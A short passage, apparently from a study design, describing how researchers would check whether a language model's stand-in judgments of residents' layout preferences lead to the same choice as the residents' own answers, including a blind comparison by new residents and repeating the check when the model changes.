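Finally, the researchers would search for a good layout twice, once using scores fitted to the residents' answers and once using scores fitted to the proxy's, and show both layouts to new residents without saying which was which. If the new residents liked the two about equally, the proxy's errors would matter little for that decision. The company would have to repeat the study whenever it switched language models, since a more capable model may be further from the residents' views than the one it replaced.
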